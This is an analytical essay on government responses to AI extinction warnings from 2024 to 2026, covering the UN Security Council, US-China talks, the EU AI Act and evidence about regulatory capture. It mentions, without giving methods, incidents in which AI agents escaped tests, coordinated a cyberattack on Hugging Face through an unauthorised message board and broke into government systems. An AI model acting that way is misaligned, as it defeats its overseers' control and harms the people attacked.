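In July 2024, Labour promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. When Narayan first became a minister in September 2025, Transformer's *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI* still described an AI bill as forthcoming. In May 2026, an MP asked him whether voluntary commitments were enough, given warnings that AI could pose existential risks. He began by pointing to rules that apply to AI "at the point of use" and to new powers over illegal content from chatbots (Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026)). Sunak's government had explained in 2024 why point-of-use rules work badly for general-purpose models.

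After the summer's incidents, Narayan defended voluntary testing but would not rule out making it compulsory, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that he was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he promised laws "wherever necessary". The measures Burnham's office announced on 30 November included the cyber bill but no law on frontier models.

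The promise to legislate had therefore become vaguer as the warnings grew stronger. Ministers could have passed a simple law requiring companies to report incidents or accept testing without predicting how AI would develop, even though they can argue that a law drafted in 2024 would have missed the problems of 2026 and that a bad law is hard to repeal. De Zoete and Burnikell also gave Burnham a reason not to wait for certainty, writing that clear evidence that companies were approaching recursive self-improvement "may only become available once it is already under way".

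## The United Nations, the European Union and China in 2026

On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the United Nations Security Council that people could lose control of AI, and asked governments for common safety standards. Britain's foreign secretary supported them. The American delegate rejected new global structures, and China's ambassador spoke mainly about who would have access to the technology. Within days Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would discuss AI incidents. The European Union already had a binding law that covered loss of control, and by December its officials were reportedly preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic.

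### India's summit and the UN panel

India hosted the fourth summit in the Bletchley series in New Delhi in February. Britain had called the first the AI Safety Summit, France called its own the AI Action Summit, and India called this one the AI Impact Summit, with people, planet and progress as its themes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out the same month, with a foreword by an Indian minister that did not mention extinction.

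The UN's new scientific panel dealt more directly with loss of control. It published a brief on AI agents and misalignment as the General Assembly opened in September. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated that summer's attack on Hugging Face through an unauthorised message board. Governments could accept this account without accepting any forecast about superintelligence, because the events had already happened. But neither the panel nor the governments' annual Global Dialogue can make rules based on such findings.

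Concern about AI had spread well beyond the countries that build it. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's general debate, up from five four years earlier. The UN's summary listed control, accountability and fair access as their main themes, so the count does not show that 128 governments feared extinction. Secretary-General António Guterres went further than most speakers. In 2023 he had attributed the existential warning to AI's creators, but he now made it himself, naming runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", with the climate crisis and inequality.

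### Why France called the meeting

France held the Security Council's rotating presidency in September. The Council had discussed AI at formal meetings since 2023, but *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this meeting as the first specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems.

The Council is responsible for international peace and security, and in 2023 Brazil had doubted that AI belonged on its agenda. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that people could misuse AI because it makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The summer's incidents, in which AI systems attacked targets without being told to, gave France a second argument. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of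 health statistics.

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. He wanted AI's capabilities to advance no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting (Shang and Tan, 2026). This was a considerable change from late 2023, when France resisted binding European rules on the models themselves, arguing that the danger lay in how people used them.

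In July Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, prepared a speech that drew parallels with the nuclear safety efforts that followed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to The Star's *AI poses biggest security challenge of decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026). The comparison is a useful warning about timing, since states founded the International Atomic Energy Agency 12 years after those attacks. It is less useful for designing inspections, because AI models are harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can count and which is enriched in only a few places. Inspectors could find the largest data centres, but anyone who obtains a finished model's weights can copy them onto ordinary disks.

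### What the four guests asked for

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, told ambassadors that the dangers were "real and imminent". He named three: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He acknowledged that many people saw the companies' warnings as marketing, but said independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. He asked governments to license frontier AI, agree on what counts as an AI incident and share incident reports.

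Bengio also rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice, saying, "They’ve told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He had some evidence for this, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefly held back some of their work that summer, though a short pause is much easier for a company to make alone than a long one.

Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". He thought companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could align it, monitor it and keep it safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A strict regulator applying this standard might forbid the next few generations of models, given the doubts about existing techniques that Britain's AI Security Institute expressed two months later. Altman also wanted common ways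 to measure capabilities, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing news of software flaws. He added that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called badly managed AI "a risk to humanity as a whole". His co-founder Jack Clark had addressed the same Council in 2023 without mentioning extinction. Amodei proposed three kinds of cooperation, each harder than the one before:

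- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- ways for states to assess frontier models and check that others are keeping their promises
- common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying other states of serious incidents

Amodei's first proposal would add little by itself, because a 1972 treaty already bans biological weapons whatever tools people use to make them. The treaty has no inspection system, which suggests his second proposal matters more.

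Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was the only guest whose company the agents had attacked, and the least willing to talk about catastrophe. He warned that science-fiction imagery and treating AI systems as people could frighten the public and distort decisions. He was more worried about unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces (step-by-step records of what an agent did), which would help investigators whether or not they believed in extinction risk.

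No Chinese developer was among the four, although *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) had cited a report that DeepSeek and Moonshot were expected to speak.

### How states answered

ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) and Shang and Tan between them record what these six governments argued.

| State | View of the problem | What it wanted |
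|---|---|---|
| France | Capabilities are outrunning control, as at the start of the atomic age | Rules agreed within the UN and a global system of governance |
| Britain | Companies cannot prevent a disaster by themselves | One set of global standards, pursued through the G20 |
| United States | Worry about control does not justify a pause | No new global structures; allies share in the benefits of American technology |
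| China | Some powers seek "digital hegemony" | Open models, free choice of technology, equal weight for development and safety |
| Russia | Human control is the first safeguard | Controls that each state sets for itself; talks between governments, by consensus |
| Liberia | Hesitation now could lead to "tomorrow’s catastrophe" | Prompt action |

In 2023 no member of the Council had repeated the word "extinction". Ed Miliband, who had replaced Cooper as Britain's foreign secretary, now came close to endorsing the industry's warnings. He said the companies were telling governments that companies could not be left to prevent disaster alone, and that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". He was agreeing that the companies needed outside control, a weaker claim than saying AI will probably kill everyone. Two months later, his plan for the G20 became Andy Burnham's proposed Manchester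 Compact.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accepted international discussion but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He objected mainly to who would make the rules, and had told the Council much the same a year earlier. The summer's incidents had therefore changed the American position at the UN very little, even though American companies' agents had caused them.

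Liberia has no frontier AI developer and would have little influence over an agreement among countries that have one. It could still suffer from an engineered virus or an escaped AI agent, so it has a reason to want rules that bind foreign companies. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had a more immediate concern. He told the General Assembly that AI might soon begin to decide what happens on the battlefield, and he wanted peace before then.

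The detailed news reports of the Council meeting do not mention any resolution or joint statement. A strong one was unlikely because the United States and Russia can each veto a resolution, and all 15 members must agree to a formal statement by the Council's president. Russia wanted human control of AI but also wanted each state to decide what that required.

### China's two fears

Fu Cong, China's ambassador, warned countries against forming an "us-vs.-them clique" in technology and forcing others to take sides. He wanted every country to be free to choose its AI and encouraged the use of open models. Many governments were likely to welcome this. Asia Times (2026) reported that in July China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. Open models would also suit Chinese companies, which publish many of the best ones.

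Delangue favoured open models too, because they spread power more widely and help defenders. Open release both helps and hinders efforts to prevent loss of control, since outside researchers can examine an open model closely but nobody can recall it. A country that wants AI to be both freely available and always under human control has to explain what happens when somebody misuses a copy.

Ten days before the meeting, China's security minister, Chen Yixin, had written about a different danger, that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order. In his article, summarised in Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026), he called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition" and warned that the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI cybersecurity model might endanger China's critical infrastructure.

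Chen was afraid of American AI, though he would presumably have counted the same models as assets if they had belonged to China. The US commerce secretary had the reverse fear in June, when he restricted Claude Mythos 5 in case Chinese military intelligence used it. Both governments worried about what the other would do with one company's models, a concern that applies even if the models obey their operators.

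Xi's statements are closer to a fear of losing control of any AI, including China's own. In Washington in September, he said the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he urged China and the United States to deal with AI's security risks together (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Chinese authorities had released a third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, with updated categories of risk, the day after Chen's article. The second version had already warned that losing control of AI could threaten human survival.

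However, a government can insist on "human control" as a principle while building AI as fast as it can. Trump claimed in September that Xi had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". Even if that was a fair summary, it would not contradict Xi's other remarks. The phrase "human control" also doesn't specify which people are in control. For a ruling party that already censors what chatbots write, it may mean political control as much as protection from a machine that resists shutdown.

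### What Trump and Xi agreed

Chinese and American officials had held no formal talks on AI since May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed to restart them when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xi then came to Washington for three days in late September. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and to begin a dialogue in November on the technology's risks and benefits. They also planned a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, and China's one-page statement gave few details.

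The channel could be valuable in a narrow set of cases. If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and started breaking into power companies in Guangdong, Chinese officials would see an attack from American servers and might retaliate. Quickly explaining that a company had lost control of its software, and sharing what Washington knew about stopping it, might prevent a much worse confrontation. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 had a similar purpose, and neither side had to trust the other's intentions to use it.

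Either government could tell the other about an incident only if it knew about it, and the company running the test would usually know first. No federal AI law required American developers to tell the federal government about an escaped agent. California's law requires some reports but generally allows 15 days. The two governments would also need to agree on which incidents are serious enough for a call. Bengio had asked the Council for such a common definition.

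The White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke of a dialogue on "superintelligence". The Trump administration uses the word for AI in general, so the dialogue's name is not an official forecast of superintelligent machines.

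*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the two sides to use the talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". After the leaders met again in Shenzhen, he told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would be much broader than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But human involvement is a weak standard, because an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour from an AI-generated list is involved in every decision and may not really be making any of them.

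At the same Shenzhen summit, Trump again opposed global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). His position was fairly consistent. He was willing to exchange information with China, the one country whose AI he considered a rival to America's, but not to let an international body decide what American companies could build.

### Europe's new powers

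Constantin reported that the European Commission called for global rules on AI in the second week of September, just after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and before Xi's visit to Washington. Besides safety, the Commission had an economic reason to want them. Developers already had to obey the EU's AI Act to sell their most capable models in Europe, and global rules would impose similar duties on companies elsewhere.

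Those duties had applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish developers for ignoring them. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine its developer. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Alder, the invented developer, had a turnover of €10 billion, it could be fined up to €300 million, far more than under California's SB 53.

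In October The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models after the summer's incidents. On 4 December, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. Opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

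The companies may have a good defence. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the tests from which the agents escaped. Legislators included the exemption because they understandably did not want to regulate every university experiment.

The Commission could answer that the duty in Article 55 to assess and reduce systemic risks covers developing a model as well as selling it, and that a duty about development means little if it begins only at release. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, although they do not bind the courts. The exemption would be harder to use if any of the agents ran on a model already on sale in Europe.

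Article 2(8) also contains an exception for "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory to collect data on how a system performs its intended task. A company whose agent broke out into the real world by accident could plausibly say that it had not conducted such a trial.

Suppose Alder tests an unreleased model in California and its agents break into a hospital's computers in Lyon. On the lawyers' reading, the AI Act might not apply, even though its preamble and the code of practice cover problems of control. French prosecutors could bring hacking charges, but they would usually have to prove that somebody intended the break-in. On the Commission's likely reading, Alder should have assessed the danger before the test, and the Commission could fine it for failing to do so.

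## How extinction warnings affect what governments regulate

The law behind the European Commission's planned investigations began as a proposal in 2021, two years before scientists and executives published the extinction statement. Many official responses to AI also have mixed origins, so it is hard to tell what the warnings changed. Critics argue that the warnings drew attention away from present harms, helped large companies influence regulation, and turned AI into a security contest. Supporters say the warnings led to testing bodies and legal duties that would not otherwise exist.

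### Attention to present harms

In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. The editorial's argument is most persuasive when applied to institutions. A legislature has few technical advisers and little time, so it can't spend the hours it gives to a hypothetical takeover on, say, software that unfairly rejects job applicants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can hide documented social and environmental harms. *Brainrot* (2026) adds addiction and the loss of skills to the list of neglected problems.

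Members of Britain's House of Lords have made the same complaint. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, they thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and wrote that these fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. They also thought that catastrophic risks, though less likely, could not be ruled out.

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that people who treat AI's future as fixed leave room only for extreme policies. For example, someone who expects extinction by default will see a worldwide "off switch" as the only serious option and rules on hiring software as irrelevant. They make the same criticism of people who expect technology to solve everything and of some critics of present harms. But they studied what the three camps wrote, and they admit it is "unclear how exactly these ideas enter the policymakers'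 imaginaries".

The distraction argument depends on several causal steps, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions one at a time. In one version, extinction warnings increase hype and investment, and the hype diverts effort from present harms. But ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and it probably prompted many of the warnings too. Companies also have a commercial reason to deal with immediate harms, because those harms damage their brands.

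### An experiment with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings that AI threatens humanity distract the public from its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, with their opening lines. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

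Hoes and Gilardi then asked three kinds of question about extreme risks, immediate risks and benefits:

- **Capability:** how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem
- **Likelihood:** how likely it was that the outcome "will occur within the next ten years"
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be "if it were to occur"

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's average ratings.

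| What people rated | Scale | First result | Result in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so some results would probably look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 in the second remained statistically significant. Even these effects were small, since an increase of 0.28 is only 7% of the scale's range.

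The drop of 0.42 in the last row is the only result that supports the distraction argument, but it was not quite statistically significant after the correction, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else.

The ratings are also evidence of what the public believes. In the June experiment, people rated AI as less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm and thought existential harm was less likely within ten years, but they expected both kinds to have a similar impact if they happened. Migineishvili and colleagues report that surveys consistently find most people more concerned than optimistic about AI's effect on everyday life. Neither finding shows how many people want a law to address extinction risk. In May, Hoes and Gilardi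 asked people about their support for AI policies, but their article focuses on beliefs about risk.

An experiment on individuals also cannot show what happens in a legislature. A survey respondent can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but a legislative committee has limited time for hearings and has to choose which subjects to cover. And reading five headlines is a much weaker influence than years of meetings with worried scientists.

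### What governments and newspapers wrote about

Official documents give more direct evidence of governments' priorities. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 American federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency papers. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, recorded whether each document mentioned a given risk and whether it described measures against that risk in detail. Researchers had chosen this model after comparing several models with human reviewers on six documents.

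| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Weak security of AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Under 6% of the documents mention AI pursuing its own goals, and more than twice as many mention discrimination. Critics are right that environmental harm and worse jobs get little attention, but AI pursuing its own goals, which supposedly displaced them, gets about as little.

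Hung and colleagues counted a bill that failed in committee the same as a law in force, and they left out general laws that also apply to AI, such as those against discrimination. They also did not test whether the extinction statement changed the pattern. Their figures make it unlikely that fear of a takeover dominated federal policy, but cannot show what officials would have written without the warnings.

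Migineishvili and colleagues read committee reports from state governments, which dwelt on AI's benefits. If anything distracted these governments from AI's present harms, it was probably enthusiasm for those benefits rather than warnings of extinction.

California also shows that a legislature can work on both kinds of danger at once, since it passed SB 1047 alongside bills on narrower problems such as deepfakes. Britain is a better example for the critics, because its AI Security Institute stopped working on bias in 2025. But ministers made that change to focus on crime and national security rather than extinction.

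News coverage had a similar balance. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find and sort 36,793 descriptions of negative effects in 12,385 articles, which outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. In the United States, 37.3% of articles covered economic, social or environmental harm and 31.1% covered malicious use. Only 20.0% covered AI safety, failures and limitations, a category that includes ordinary malfunctions as well as loss of control. The sample excludes most articles behind paywalls, so it may underrepresent the newspapers that officials read.

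### Company influence

Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers its regulators towards its own interests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI regulation is especially vulnerable because officials who know little about the technology seek advice from the companies that sell it. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) describes the influence of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on policy as regulatory capture, and argues that workers should have an equal voice. Extinction warnings could make capture worse, because if the greatest danger comes from models that do not exist yet, the companies building them can present themselves as the only people who understand it.

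In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for this kind of influence in about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach counts ten industry representatives but gives the total number of witnesses as 16 in one place and 21 in another, so industry's share was either 63% or 48%. Leach also lists Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, as partly from industry.

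Leach sorted passages of testimony by theme and identified three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators accepted: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies are building it in line with American values. Senators sometimes left out the witnesses' caveats. Sam Altman said OpenAI's systems could not yet cure cancer or solve climate change, but Senator Richard Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

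It is harder to show that senators got these ideas from the industry. Leach quotes Nvidia's William Dally saying that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker did not get it from Dally's testimony. Leach also illustrates the themes with quotations but does not count how often each theme came up.

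None of the three ideas depends on a risk of extinction, and all of them support light regulation, so companies that wanted fewer rules had better arguments than extinction risk. The idea that AI was unstoppable also did not keep Blumenthal from supporting regulation. In 2023 he dismissed calls for a pause, saying, "I don't think it's going to happen." Two years later he and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have kept untested frontier models off the market.

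The companies' lobbying also fits poorly with the simplest version of the capture argument. If they had issued the warnings to obtain favourable laws, they should have supported the laws that followed. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Microsoft and Meta supported a ban on state AI rules. Kutterer writes that whether to regulate foundation model developers was one of the "most contentious and heavily lobbied topics" in the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Most of the resulting laws also exempt small developers, which would be surprising if the laws were meant to protect large developers from competition.

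The evidence better fits a subtler version of the capture argument, in which warnings gave company heads access to prime ministers and let them appear responsible while they resisted or weakened binding rules. The best example is the Seoul commitments, in which each company chose its own limits. Companies could gain from this even if they believed the warnings.

Companies and people who worry about extinction were both well funded in this debate. Thorstad notes that the Future of Life Institute, which wants much stricter rules than the companies do, received more than $600 million, a huge sum for an advocacy group. But neither side's spending shows which laws it changed.

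### Security and the race

An extinction warning also presents AI as a source of power. In the manifesto that Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligence would eventually escape everyone's control. On their reading, the manifesto also implies that whoever controlled the technology first would briefly hold immense power. A general who believes only the second claim has a reason to develop the technology quickly. When Donald Trump and House speaker Mike Johnson responded to the warnings of September 2026, both soon turned to the risk of losing to China.

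But governments had already started to compete. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach that compared the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as an inevitable and disruptive force that required leadership. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, recounts how a commission created by the US Congress warned in 2021 that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The US government restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared.

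The warnings may still have intensified the competition. In Hung and colleagues' collection, 415 of the 684 documents mention national security, but many of those would exist without the warnings, since armed forces buy AI and spies try to steal it. Leach's witnesses also argued for an American lead by citing markets and democracy, without relying on superintelligence.

The full warning can also discourage a race. A government gains much less from building superintelligence first if it expects that nobody will be able to control it, so it has a reason to negotiate with its rivals. But Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up their channel for AI incidents two weeks after Trump dismissed the extinction warnings, which suggests that the agents that escaped over the summer were enough to bring about the agreement.

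### Testing bodies and new duties

Britain provides the best evidence that the warnings led governments to do something new. In early 2023 the government announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce to secure "sovereign capabilities" and encourage wide use of AI, as part of a plan to make the country a science and technology superpower by 2030. Ministers shifted the taskforce towards safety soon after the extinction statement, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*. To lead it, they chose Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur who had signed the letter calling for a pause and had warned against a reckless race to build human-level AI. The taskforce became the world's first AI safety institute.

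Britain's AI safety institute is stronger evidence than most that the warnings affected policy, because its funding existed before the extinction warning and the purpose of that funding changed afterwards. Sunak also quoted the warning in the speech announcing the institute. But other causes are possible. The original funding announcement already mentioned making Britain "a global standard bearer for AI safety", and ministers were looking for an international role after Brexit. A House of Lords committee had proposed a global summit on AI ethics as early as 2018. The warnings may have had more influence on what the institute studied than on whether Britain created it.

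Some legal duties also suggest that extinction warnings have influenced regulation. A government concerned only with criminals misusing AI would have little reason to ask a company whether its model had copied itself or deceived its developers. Biden's order, California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice all address behaviour of this kind, which people had worried about for years but legislators rarely addressed before 2023. Still, a developer might want to prevent deception simply because a dishonest product is unreliable, so a rule about loss of control doesn't prove that its drafters feared extinction.

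Thorstad thinks extinction warnings have received more policy attention than the arguments for them justify, and cites Sunak's summit, SB 1047 and the Future of Life Institute's money. He adds that weaker evidence for distant threats makes work on poverty and global health relatively more attractive.

Thorstad's examples show more interest in extinction than commitment to preventing it. The countries at the summit did not mention extinction in their declaration, SB 1047 never became law, and the institute was privately funded. Governments could also have good reasons to test models even if he is right about power-seeking machines, because the same tests can reveal whether a model could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. This is partly why the Trump administration kept the American testing centre despite rejecting the extinction framing.

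### The history of a threshold

The compute threshold is a useful test of the warnings' influence because governments used it again and again, and often explained why.

| Text | Threshold | Misuse it names | Closest concern to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | 10^26 operations | Weapons and cyberattacks | Models that evade human control |
| EU AI Act, agreed in December 2023 | 10^25 | Weapons and cyberattacks | Unintended problems of control |
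| SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | 10^26 and $100 million in training costs | Weapons and cyberattacks | Extinction, but only in a committee's analysis |
| SB 53, signed in September 2025 | 10^26; most duties also require $500 million in revenue | Weapons and cyberattacks | Loss of control |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | None | Cyberattacks | None |

President Biden's executive order on AI was the "first living example" of a compute threshold, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The order's stated purpose was national security, and the dangers it named were mainly forms of misuse. An official said the administration chose 10^26 operations because that threshold would leave out existing models but probably catch the next generation, according to an article republished by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank (CNAS (2023)).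 The government could therefore start collecting reports without imposing duties on any product already on sale.

No one had calculated that models become deadly at 10^26 operations when that threshold was chosen. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) says a threshold should serve as an "initial filter" that officials use to decide which models to examine more closely.

The negotiators of the EU's AI Act treated its lower computation threshold as a sign of "high-impact capabilities", but they also had a practical reason for relying on computation. As the law firm Pinsent Masons points out, they wrote in the preamble that developers reserve computing power in advance and so know early whether the rules will apply.

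A day after the deal, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) complained that the threshold was too high, because only GPT-4 and perhaps two or three other models exceeded it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) predicted in April 2026 that tens of models would pass it within months. Experts and some governments wanted an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Officials had chosen the threshold as a stand-in for the most advanced models of 2023, and models that large soon became ordinary. If they had derived it from a level of danger, they could have checked whether the danger had changed.

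Extinction entered the debate over California's SB 1047 through the Assembly committee's analysis, but the bill's text does not mention it. The people who drafted such rules admitted that the thresholds were an imperfect start, according to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* The investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if the 10^26 threshold was "the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer".

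The number outlived both the veto and Biden's order and reappeared in SB 53, probably because it was familiar and easy to apply.

Governments can reasonably choose a rule because it is easy to apply. JOLT Digest (2026) argues that developers need to know whether a law covers them, and that a test with several subjective parts would leave them too uncertain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) credits Biden's order with showing that governments could run a reporting system based on computation, although they had to trust the companies' own figures.

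Oldenburg and Papyshev object that choosing a threshold also means assuming where the danger lies. If officials look for risk in the largest models, they may overlook a small system that treats workers badly. The British government had insisted in 2022 that it should "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself", and the EU had started from a similar position. With a threshold, governments regulate a model before anyone uses it. This shift is the best evidence in the threshold's history that the extinction debate had some influence, because regulating the model makes sense if it might be dangerous by itself. But it makes just as much sense if the model might help someone build a weapon, which is the danger officials described in most detail.

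### Other possible causes

A government that acts soon after a warning may be acting for some other reason, and even a vivid warning may not lead to action. In 2019 Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, his speech led to no immediate policy.

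ChatGPT is the main alternative explanation for what happened in 2023. It had 100 million monthly users early that year, months before the extinction statement, and *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) finds that media coverage shifted towards AI's dangers after its release. Fear of losing control of AI was growing even before ChatGPT, according to Fast and Horvitz's study of 30 years of *New York Times* articles, which *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes. ChatGPT probably made politicians pay attention to AI, and the scientists' statement then gave them a particular way to describe its risks.

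In 2026, the effects of the warnings are harder to separate from those of incidents and cyberattacks. The House kill-switch bill followed the escape of OpenAI's agents and was ready about seven weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so his warning cannot have caused it. Most of Andy Burnham's firmer measures were responses to the cyberattack on Britain's welfare department. But people who already feared losing control of AI were more likely to see an escaped agent as an early sign of something worse, so the warnings may have affected how politicians understood the incidents even where they did not prompt a bill.

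Concern about jobs seems a weaker explanation for the rules on frontier models. Only 36 of Hung and colleagues' documents mention inequality or worse jobs, and a duty to test for biological weapons would not help people who lose work to AI. But voters worried about work may support politicians who promise to be tough on AI companies, even if the resulting law doesn't address jobs.

Elections have had a clearer effect on regulation than extinction warnings. Britain's Labour government promised binding rules for powerful models two weeks after taking office in 2024. Trump revoked Biden's reporting duties on his first day back in the White House, although the scientific arguments had not changed overnight. Both presidents had access to the same extinction statement, as did governments in London, Brussels and Beijing, which each took a different approach.

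Comparing dates will therefore not settle how much the warnings mattered. Oldenburg and Papyshev suggest interviewing the people involved. Early drafts of the laws would also help, particularly if they showed who first proposed a clause on self-replication or loss of control, and the stated reason.
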